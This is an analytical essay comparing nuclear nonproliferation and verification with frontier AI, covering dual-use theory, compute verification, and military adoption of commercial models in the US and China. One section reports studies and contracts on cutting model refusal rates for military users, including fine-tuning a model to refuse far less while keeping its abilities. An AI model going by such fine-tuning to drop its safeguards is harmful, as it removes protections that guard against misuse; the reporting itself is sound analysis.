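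In the preceding quarter, inspectors had visited only Bushehr, Iran's undamaged nuclear power station, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%. The reactor half of the bargain still works there much as its designers hoped, with a foreign supplier providing the fuel and inspectors checking it.

Iran says it cannot discuss resuming inspections elsewhere while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. It has also complained that the United States is offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and it wants the IAEA to keep inspection data confidential. These arguments suit a government with something to hide, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, calls access a legal obligation. But the bargain does have a real weakness. A state that opens its plants to inspectors also reveals more about them to potential attackers, and safeguards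 have not reliably protected states from attack. According to the publisher's introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a good number of the programmes attacked in the past were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards.

Diplomacy has not yet resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. After Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June 2026, Grossi said that an Iranian pledge not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). Iran has since repeated that it will not send its enriched uranium abroad as part of any deal (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

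### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

Critics of Atoms for Peace usually cite India and Iran, but two cases cannot show whether civilian help makes weapons more likely in general. Fuhrmann (2009) tested this in *Spreading Temptation*, using a new dataset of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Help that involved no sensitive technology, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, also raised the risk, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

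The article drew published replies, collected in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). In his own research, Kroenig emphasizes a narrower kind of help, namely bomb designs and technology for enrichment or reprocessing. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in any study of this kind, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign cooperation agreements. The agreements may therefore be partly a result of its ambition.

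Miller instead asked whether countries that build power reactors are more likely to seek the bomb. He did not count research reactors or agreements that never led to construction. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements related to nuclear power without starting to build a power reactor. Of the countries that did start building one, or inherited one, 28 never pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Seventeen countries pursued them from 1954 onwards, and the energy programme came first in only five of them. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before its weapons programme began, and historians dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb at all.

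For the statistical test, Miller treated each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 as one observation and calculated how often a weapons programme began the following year.

| Status of power reactors | Observations | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
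| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The first comparison favours reactors and the second counts against them, but neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The rates are based on very few cases, since 0.17% of 592 observations is one weapons programme and 0.51% of 780 is four. Miller then ran nine regressions, combining three measures of an energy programme with three sets of controls, such as wealth, industrial capacity and rivalry with other states. None showed a clear effect, and in seven the estimated effect was less proliferation. In one of the other two, the estimated odds of starting a weapons programme were 40% higher for states with power reactors built or under construction, and about seven times as high for states with an industrial base.

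Miller acknowledges that, with so few weapons programmes, the regressions could easily miss a moderate effect. They are better evidence against the old fear that power reactors would routinely lead to bombs. The evidence is similarly thin for countries that had already begun weapons programmes. Four of the nine with energy programmes got the bomb, compared with three of the eight without. Moving North Korea into the group with energy programmes changes the success rates from 44% and 38% to 50% and 29%.

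Miller's explanation is that power reactors bring technical help but also political obstacles, including attention from spies and inspectors. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of weapons programmes, analysts underestimated the programme 15% of the time when the country had power reactors and 52% of the time when it did not. Declassification is selective, so those figures may be skewed. Countries pursuing weapons were also under American sanctions in 29% of the years when they had power reactors and 9% of the years when they did not.

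Sanctions hurt more when a country's electricity depends on imported fuel. In 1977, when the United States pressed Taiwan over its nuclear programme, most Taiwanese officials at one meeting wanted to accept the American demands. Nuclear plants would soon provide half of the island's electricity, and the Americans controlled the fuel.

Much of Miller's disagreement with Fuhrmann results from what each study counts. The plutonium for India's first bomb, for example, came from a research reactor supplied under the kind of agreement that Fuhrmann includes and Miller leaves out. Miller does not deny that nuclear know-how helps a country build a bomb, but says that testing such a broad claim would be close to tautological. It seems likely that civilian assistance makes a bomb easier to build, and that a power industry dependent on foreign suppliers gives a country more to lose by trying. Countries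 risk losing that supply largely because exporting governments feared their assistance would help build bombs and attached conditions to it.

### What held the bargain together

Physics explains part of the record, since a country can run reactors on imported fuel without having material it could use in a bomb. Uranium is also easier to inspect because it has mass and emits radiation, and removing any of it from a site reduces the stock there.

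But an enrichment plant can physically enrich uranium beyond 5%, and India was able to separate plutonium in the 1960s. The treaty permits its members to own both enrichment and plutonium-separation plants under safeguards. Governments that held back did so partly for their own security and political reasons. Inspectors who might detect misuse, suppliers who could refuse to sell, and powerful states that threatened sanctions also restrained them. Dalton (2026) describes how the United States worked to limit proliferation through institutions, alliances and domestic law, often with Soviet cooperation. Israel, India and Pakistan were among the states that acquired nuclear weapons despite these efforts.

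Supply control also works only while there are few suppliers and they broadly agree. In 2017, by Miller's count, 31 countries had operating nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the common water-cooled reactors. All but one of the twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. CNAS, a Washington think tank, judges that the United States is losing its ability to exert this control through reactor sales. It also expects sanctions to become less effective and rivalry with Russia and China to hinder cooperation.

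## At which level do civilian and military uses part?

A power station is easy to tell apart from a warhead, but one enrichment plant can supply the uranium for both. Whether a technology's civilian and military uses are separate therefore depends on which part of it one examines. Nuclear technology and AI both have at least four levels: knowledge, materials, facilities and end products. For AI, these are research and code, chips and data, data centres and training runs, and finally models and the systems developers build on them.

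| Level | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Mostly shared, except for bomb design | Almost entirely shared |
| Materials | Partly separate: ordinary reactor fuel cannot explode, but some richer materials serve both uses | Mostly shared: chips and general training data serve both uses, while data for a particular task may be military |
| Facilities | Partly separate: most reactors are civilian, but a fuel plant can serve either use | Shared: a large data centre is visible, but its purpose is not |
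| End products | Separate, with a few exceptions | Models are shared, software systems are partly separate, and weapons are separate |

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) divides AI differently, roughly in the order developers build and release a system. Alan Hickey, who works at OpenAI, starts with inputs (data, algorithms and computing power) and then considers the trained model's capabilities. The third stage is use cases, in which developers combine the model with other software or hardware, and the last is deployment, which covers who uses the system and under what rules. Hickey rates how easily an observer could tell civilian from military use at each stage. Algorithms score "very low", data low, computing power low to medium, and software systems medium. Only hardware scores high.

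### From research to finished weapons

Reactor engineers and bomb designers start from the same physics, and their work diverges only when the bomb designer has to make fissile material explode. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) quotes a 1957 CIA estimate that a country with large reactors and processing plants would need "relatively little investment" in weapons research to start a bomb programme.

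AI research has no clear equivalent of bomb design. A training method that makes a model better at making long plans will help it schedule deliveries to supermarkets and to army depots. The knowledge specific to military use is mostly about connecting a model to sensors, command systems and weapons, which engineers can do after the model is finished.

Inspectors can measure differences between nuclear materials, such as enrichment. A chip's type reveals less about its use, because the same kinds go into phones, games consoles and banks. Hickey expects military equipment in the field to use older types of chip, since an army cares more about durability, security and reliability than about speed. That could help an observer identify the chips inside a missile, but not those in a data centre where analysts study satellite images or engineers design weapons. For the same reason, export controls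 on advanced chips often hold back both civilian and military work in a country.

Training data is better evidence of a model's purpose late in training than early on. Developers start with general text, which indicates little, but a fine-tuning set of labelled images of missile launchers would be hard to explain as civilian. However, fine-tuning is cheap, so a state could buy or build a civilian model and adapt it in private.

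Outsiders can often find data centres, as they can enrichment plants. A large training run uses a great deal of electricity and water and gives off heat, and satellites might detect some of this. But *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors can measure how close the uranium in an enrichment plant is to weapons grade. In a data centre, they could count the chips and estimate how much computation the chips had done, but they could not tell from those figures what the computation was for.

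A finished model is no easier to classify as civilian or military, and Hickey expects the difficulty to grow as models become more general. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could also help medics decide which wounded soldiers to treat first. Once developers turn the model into a software system, an observer could learn something from its users, its documents and the network it runs on, though most of that is hidden from outsiders.

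Weapons are easier to identify. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that works against short- and medium-range missiles. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy it near Russia, because it would have done little against Russia's own missiles, and the United States could credibly present it as a defence against Iran. More general software might weaken such assurances, since a program that predicts the path of a medium-range missile may also learn to predict the path of a longer-range one. But the interceptor would still have a limited range, and extending it takes engineering that other states may notice.

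Hickey's last stage, deployment, includes a rough measure of how much civilian progress helps the armed forces. If an x percent improvement in civilian capability improves military capability by y percent, a ratio y/x close to one means the two are hard to separate. In July 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low, mainly because models were too unreliable for many military settings. That reason weakens as models improve. A more lasting reason is that drones have to compute quickly on board with little weight and power, so they use different models from those in an office assistant. Military planning and weapons research face no such limits, so their models are likely to be similar to civilian ones.

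Civilian and military uses therefore separate later in AI than in nuclear technology. Nuclear inspectors can report missing material before anyone has built a bomb. If inspectors can recognise military AI only when it is part of a weapon, they will have much less warning, and a software update could change what the weapon does after they have left.

### Detection and disclosure

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed their theory to explain why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. A state that signs an arms control agreement wants to know whether the other side is cheating, but it doesn't want to reveal its own secrets in return. Daley gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so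 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered only three, because inspectors could also spy. The treaty both countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

Distinguishability determines how much information the parties need, which Vaynman and Volpe call the detection problem. They assess it from four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A warship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks.
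- **Development.** The military version may need its own equipment and production methods, or it may come off the same production line.
- **Deployment.** Armed forces may keep the technology in different places from civilians, or operate it differently.
- **Speed of conversion.** The longer it takes to turn the civilian version into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

Integration determines how much harm inspectors could do, which is the disclosure problem. It depends on how many uses the technology has and how cheaply people can adopt it, and Vaynman and Volpe score it separately for the armed forces and the economy. Artillery, for instance, is common in armies but has few civilian uses beyond setting off avalanches safely. Suppose two countries agree to ban armed drones and allow civilian ones. Inspectors would have to visit drone factories, where they could also learn the weaknesses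 of permitted military drones, how many drones the host country could build in a war, and the designs that give its manufacturers a commercial advantage.

Combining the two scores gives four predictions. Vaynman and Volpe tested them on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. Some technologies changed category over time, so there are 29 cases.

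| | Narrow use | Wide use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles to agreement. 2 cases: early satellites, and long-range rockets from 1970 | A disclosure problem, which states can manage by limiting inspection. 16 cases, including warships and aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish | A detection problem, which states can manage with intrusive inspection or a narrower agreement. 6 cases, including nuclear technology | Both problems, so agreements fail. 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons, and satellites from 1970 |

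Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". Arms control is much easier outside it. For example, the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without inspections, because intelligence services could tell warships from merchant ships during construction.

Satellites moved into the dead zone during the 1970s, as they took on more uses and the military and civilian versions became more alike. In 1978 the Carter administration set out to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that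 inspections could pose an unacceptable risk because of what they would disclose.

This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because the same two governments signed an agreement limiting long-range missiles in June 1979, while the satellite talks were making no progress. Bad relations cannot easily explain why one negotiation succeeded and the other failed. They may still explain part of what followed, since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December ended a period of better relations.

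The data as a whole are less decisive. The scores are judgements, and the people making them presumably knew which negotiations had failed. Vaynman and Volpe treat several cases, including hypersonic vehicles and torpedoes, as neutral because other factors may explain the outcome. They generously count the Biological Weapons Convention, the one agreement in the dead zone, as support for the theory because it has serious verification problems. They claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder when other things are equal.

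### Why states let inspectors into nuclear plants

Vaynman and Volpe class nuclear technology among the cases where civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish, which is nearly the reverse of the usual contrast with AI. Klyman and Piliero wrote of "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear activity, and Hickey, who takes the idea of distinguishability from Vaynman and Volpe, also describes nuclear uses as clearly divided. Besides noting the shared fuel plants, Vaynman and Volpe point out that a weapons programme can look like an energy programme until its last stage, and that a state can convert quickly once it has the material. An American intelligence estimate from 1963 described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

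Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different levels of nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe scored the capacity to produce fissile material, where civilian and military uses overlap most. Klyman and Piliero were describing a power station that buys its fuel from abroad. Each description is correct for the part of the technology it covers.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted inspection because nuclear technology has few uses. It produces electricity, explosives and radioactive isotopes, at great expense and usually on separate sites. An inspector who counts fuel assemblies learns almost nothing about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries.

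Vaynman and Volpe's main example is West Germany in 1967, during the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Officials in Bonn feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets. Citing an American memo from that March, Vaynman and Volpe write that the officials did not raise any danger to West Germany's armed forces or to the rest of its economy. The officials also saw an advantage in inspection because it would let the Soviet government confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would reduce its reasons to attack. In December, President Lyndon Johnson tried to calm the fear of espionage by offering to open all peaceful American nuclear facilities to the same inspectors.

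The memo that Vaynman and Volpe cite came from the State Department's head of intelligence and also shows how unpopular the treaty was. *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967) described widespread criticism and hostility in West Germany, although the cabinet had reportedly agreed in principle not to oppose the treaty. Five weeks later, *Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967) concluded that Bonn might now be trying to kill the treaty if it could avoid most of the blame. The complaint about espionage may therefore have been partly a tactic, but that does not necessarily weaken Vaynman and Volpe's argument. A government looking for objections had a strong reason to say that inspectors would expose its army. If West Germany did not say so, the claim was probably hard to make.

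Narrow use helped make the treaty acceptable, but so did Washington's willingness to accept suggestions from West Germany, which signed in 1969. Washington put some of these suggestions into the draft, according to a summary of *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), a briefing paper for Johnson's trip to Bonn that April. Narrow use doesn't protect the nuclear plants themselves, as Iran's complaints about inspection and attack show, but it limits how much else is at risk.

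### Is AI in the dead zone?

In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe expected military AI to look like civilian AI from the outside, with any signs of its purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would therefore need access to a system's inner workings. Because AI was spreading through the armed forces and the economy, that access could expose weaknesses in many other systems. Vaynman and Volpe concluded that attempts to control military AI would face "insurmountable challenges" and suggested that states regulate behaviour instead, even though they would then discover a violation only after the damage.

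The forecast extrapolates the theory to a kind of technology that the data leave out. Vaynman and Volpe included only weapons and the vehicles or systems that carry them. They excluded components and technologies that improve other weapons, such as electricity, engines and semiconductors. This was sound, because states had little to gain from limiting most of these technologies and never seriously considered treaties to do so. Counting them as failures would have made the theory look stronger than it was. But AI is much more like electricity than like a battleship, so the 29 cases do not directly test what happens when states want to limit a technology of this kind.

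The excluded technologies also vary in how easily their civilian and military uses can be told apart. In a quick scoring, Vaynman and Volpe rated semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, which would put them in the dead zone. They rated stealth technology as widely used but easy to distinguish, so an enabling technology can still have distinguishable civilian and military uses.

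Their own rules call for including an enabling technology in the assessment of each weapon that uses it. They moved towards this approach in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They still placed AI itself in the dead zone and rejected an IAEA for general models, but they now considered how AI affects weapons that observers can currently recognise. AI often makes these weapons harder to recognise. For example, a warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so a state could fit missile launchers to a self-steering cargo ship and leave few outward signs.

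Rockets are the most encouraging precedent for separating civilian and military uses. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States could find the sites by satellite but could not tell which purpose a rocket served. In 1964 it proposed a freeze on long-range missiles with inspections of both military and space facilities, and the Soviet Union refused. Later, both countries moved missiles into underground silos, where they were more likely to survive an attack, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two apart, and in the missile negotiations of the 1970s the United States stopped asking for inspections.

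Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments could use policy to do something similar for AI. Armed forces might run their models on distinct hardware or isolated networks, or build digital markers into their systems to identify them as military. Leading states and companies would form a cartel to set these standards and make others follow them.

The rocket case only partly supports this plan. Generals wanted silos for military reasons, and satellites could photograph the silos. A digital marker has no such military value, a state that intends to cheat can leave it out, and an inspector has to get inside the system to look for it. AI is more likely to follow the rocket pattern where military needs differ visibly from civilian ones, as they may for missiles and some drones. It is less likely to do so in planning, intelligence and research. The satellite case also shows that civilian and military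 technologies can become harder to distinguish over time.

Governments could avoid the detection problem by agreeing on the same rules for civilian and military AI. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run that uses more than a certain amount of computation, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would not have to sort civilian runs from military ones, but they could still learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, which sites do national security work and how its leading companies train their models.

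It is unclear whether states could accept that exposure. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe. Baker proposes building checks into advanced chips that would confirm compliance without revealing the data or the model. Baker also argues that some remaining secrets, such as the locations of data centres, would be no more sensitive than the locations of nuclear weapon bases, which the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed to each other. Baker's conclusion depends on engineers first developing the checks. Daley, writing three years later, reports that researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says it is unproven that such methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

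## Do armed forces use the same models as everyone else?

The American armed forces now do much of their paperwork, planning and intelligence analysis with models that the public can also buy. Armed forces mostly use smaller models, trained for the job, to pick out vehicles in drone video or steer drones that have lost their radio link. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that the Defense Department would adopt commercial models, customise them with its own data and build its own tools where necessary, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

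A commercial model usually reaches a soldier in stages, and with each stage it looks less like the civilian product. A company trains the model and sometimes adjusts how it behaves. Engineers then install it on a government network, connect it to military data and, in some cases, build it into a larger system for running operations.

### The weights and the refusals

Military and civilian users largely share the same base weights. In a January 2026 AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to give the armed forces the newest models within 30 days of public release, and to make meeting that deadline a main criterion for buying models. No company could train a separate frontier model in 30 days, so Hegseth evidently expected the armed forces to use the commercial ones. Adapting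 them has taken longer. Work on a military version of ChatGPT began in February 2026, and users got it on 31 August, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

The Pentagon may also influence the commercial models that civilians use. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contracts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July 2025. The contracts allow the Pentagon to give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, and briefings on missions and threats to guide development. One stated aim was the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The government redacted much of the text, and it is unclear whether military feedback has changed any public model.

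Companies sometimes change a model's behaviour for military customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the company's government models "refuse less" when they handle classified material and better understand intelligence and defence documents.

The Pentagon wanted something similar from OpenAI. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document released under a freedom of information lawsuit asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the final contract does not include it. The document is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI supplied.

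Some test results help explain the request. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 questions to 31 public models and three military ones. US Army veterans wrote the questions to be realistic and likely to be refused. The table gives some of the results. The remaining responses were evasive or blank, or the model lacked the information to answer.

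| Model | Answered | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, a version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned on military text | 3.0% | 96.7% |

Ordinary models are more useful to soldiers than these figures suggest, because the veterans were looking for questions that models would refuse. In another military test, *ARMOR 2025* (2026), no model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if ordinary models look unsuitable.

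The last two rows of the table are more relevant to whether military and civilian models are distinct. Fine-tuning on military text barely changed how often the model refused. When the company altered EdgeRunner 20B to refuse less, it answered 69.5% of the questions, and its results on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2%. A developer can change how often a model refuses while leaving most of its abilities intact. An inspector who compared the two versions would have little reason to call one civilian and the other military.

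### Onto military networks

Most American military users use these models through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, when the portal had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million (Fortune, 2026). Within weeks, it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026).

ChatGPT on GenAI.mil offers chat, file uploads, projects and custom assistants, which a ChatGPT subscriber would recognise. In its announcement, the Pentagon promised "a familiar commercial experience". OpenAI suggested uses such as summarising policy documents, reviewing contracts and filling in compliance checklists. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat.

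The hosting is specific to the military. Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT all run at the Pentagon's Impact Level 5, which Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, describes as the highest authorisation for sensitive but unclassified data. One military agency builds the computing environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. OpenAI promises in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) to keep data from the portal in the government environment and not to train its public models on them.

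These precautions can leave the military user worse off than a civilian. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an American official said that 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on the portal, which did not let other software call the models, did not let the official build agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own), and did not work inside an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, and access may vary, since the Pentagon was already training sailors to build agents in July. In nuclear technology, by contrast, weapons designers use more highly enriched uranium than power companies do.

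Classified networks took longer to open to commercial models. Anthropic was the first frontier company on them, through a partnership with the data analysis company Palantir announced in November 2024. Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the Pentagon signed agreements in May 2026 with a larger group that included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. According to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*, the Pentagon has said that models on these networks will help combine data, follow events on the battlefield and make decisions.

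OpenAI's classified models run only in the cloud. The company says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it runs its own safety software there, has cleared staff involved and does not supply "guardrails off" models. By its account, then, even a model on a secret network has had safety training and remains under the company's supervision. Most of the additional work is in security and integration. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, has complained that commercial models take a lot of work to fit into classified systems and that officials could not simply switch on another one.

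### Inside Maven

The best-documented military system that uses a general model is Maven Smart System, a program for finding targets and running operations. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, and Palantir built the software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how a strike passes through it:

1. The system collects data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The American command for the Middle East connected it to 179 sources in 2024.
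2. Computer-vision models, which analyse images, find possible targets and mark them with a yellow box.
3. An analyst checks the labels on a shared map.
4. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target, taking account of time, distance and fuel.
5. A user selects one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Staff also use a general language model alongside these steps. Analysts can ask it questions in ordinary English, have it look for patterns in thousands of earlier detections, or use it to develop possible courses of action. It also helps staff look up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. The model was Claude until 2026, when the Pentagon replaced it with other companies' models. Michael said in September that Maven had finished switching months earlier, and that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster.

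That replacement is strong evidence that the armed forces use the same general models as everyone else. It also shows that little of Maven depends on any one of these models, since the data feeds, the vision models and the links to weapons stayed in place while the language model changed.

Maven was already saving a lot of labour before it included a frontier language model. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. Claude was not available on classified networks until late 2024, so most of this gain probably came from vision models, combined data and a better interface. Communications and computers had also improved over those twenty years. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts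 had spent about 97% of their time gathering data.

An anonymous official at the government agency that handles satellite imagery said computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and language models had made it another five times faster. The figures are hard to check, and they measure speed, not whether the system selected the right targets. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026.

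Maven is also becoming harder to classify as a weapons system. Stanley said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, and that the Pentagon was adding information about supply chains, budgets and unit readiness. A large retailer would want similar information about its own warehouses.

### China's military and open weights

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can obtain capable models without signing a contract. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model on a private network and fine-tune it, and the developer may never know who did so. Most Chinese AI laboratories publish their weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

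Researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army started with American open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that they had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges it very likely that Chinese military intelligence has used foreign models, including Meta's and OpenAI's, as well as Chinese ones. It also describes a December 2024 patent application from a state-owned defence institute for training a military language model on material from spies, intercepted signals, satellites and public sources. As in the American case, the proposal combines a general method with secret data.

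During 2025 DeepSeek became the most visible supplier. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that year that referred to DeepSeek's models and only one that referred to Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). One notice, from a military unit in Anhui province, asked for a cyber training range that could work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and included "intelligent attack" among its functions, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found that some Chinese military experts wanted to build DeepSeek into the whole chain of command and intelligence, while some powerful institutions remained sceptical.

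A larger study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals covering command, intelligence and targeting. It is less useful on this point because the requests date from 2023 and 2024, before most of the interest in DeepSeek. Suppliers are a further sign of overlap. Companies with no reported state ownership won 764 of the Chinese military AI contracts analysed in CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, more than either of the other two groups, and often advertised that they worked on dual-use technology.

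None of this evidence shows what soldiers use. A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, and a patent shows what an institute thought of. The PLA also has no reason to publish its most sensitive purchases. Still, the documents establish that parts of the Chinese armed forces want the same models that Chinese companies and students download.

### Where armed forces need something else

General-purpose models are a poor fit for many weapons. Drones have little computing power on board, and an enemy may jam their radio link to a data centre. OpenAI told Nextgov that ChatGPT's need for connectivity and computing power made it unsuitable for combat. OpenAI has also argued that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on the device, which its agreement for classified networks does not provide.

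Project Maven started with a specialised model. According to Lawfare, a startup charged $120,000 to train it on unclassified drone videos for an early demonstration, and it could put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. A government intelligence agency later took responsibility for producing Maven's vision models. Their training data make their purpose much easier to recognise than a chatbot's. The Decoder's *Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research*, a summary of the Reuters analysis, describes Chinese projects including drone swarms that recognise targets on their own. That task also favours small models. Separate models can still depend on civilian technology. The Intercept cites a *New York Times* report on fully autonomous drones whose software ran on Nvidia chips.

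Small language models are a less clear case. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) built EdgeRunner 20B by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The model can run on a device with no network connection. They compared it with GPT-5, then one of the best models in the world, on four military tests at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two. In the other seven, the difference could have been due to chance.

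That is impressive for a small model, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good. The cybersecurity test had only 142 questions, and at the middle level of effort EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors on it than GPT-5 but still counted as tied. For three of the four tests, the company also generated questions with a version of the process that had produced the training data, although it removed close duplicates and had army officers check the results. The tests mainly measured knowledge of military doctrine, which is what the fine-tuning added. And EdgeRunner 20B is a commercial model fine-tuned for military use, so it supports the case for specialising models but not for developing them separately.

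The "one model" claim covers most military AI by number of users, at least in the United States. More than 2 million people used GenAI.mil in one week, while CSIS's figures imply about 80,000 users for Maven in the spring of 2026. The claim holds for drafting, translation, coding, logistics, planning and much intelligence analysis, but for only one component of Maven and very little of the software that recognises a tank or steers a drone. It probably covers a much smaller share of military AI when measured by effect on the battlefield.

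That share may be growing. Hegseth's January memorandum included a project to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. General models are well suited to planning, and the Pentagon intends to use agents at every stage.

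## Who pays for the technology, and what follows from that?

Governments paid for the atomic bomb and much of the early work on power reactors, while private companies pay for frontier AI. Armed forces buy a small part of what those companies sell.

### Public money for bombs and reactors

The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. In its most expensive year it took about 0.4% of American output. The government was its only investor and only customer.

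*Atomic Audit*, a 1998 study that Stephen Schwartz edited for the Brookings Institution, put American spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. That averages nearly $100 billion a year, or about $200 billion at today's prices. Only about 7% of the total went on making the warheads, while more than half went on the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carried them. The Federation of American Scientists cites a projection of nearly $1 trillion over the next decade for operating, maintaining and modernising American nuclear forces.

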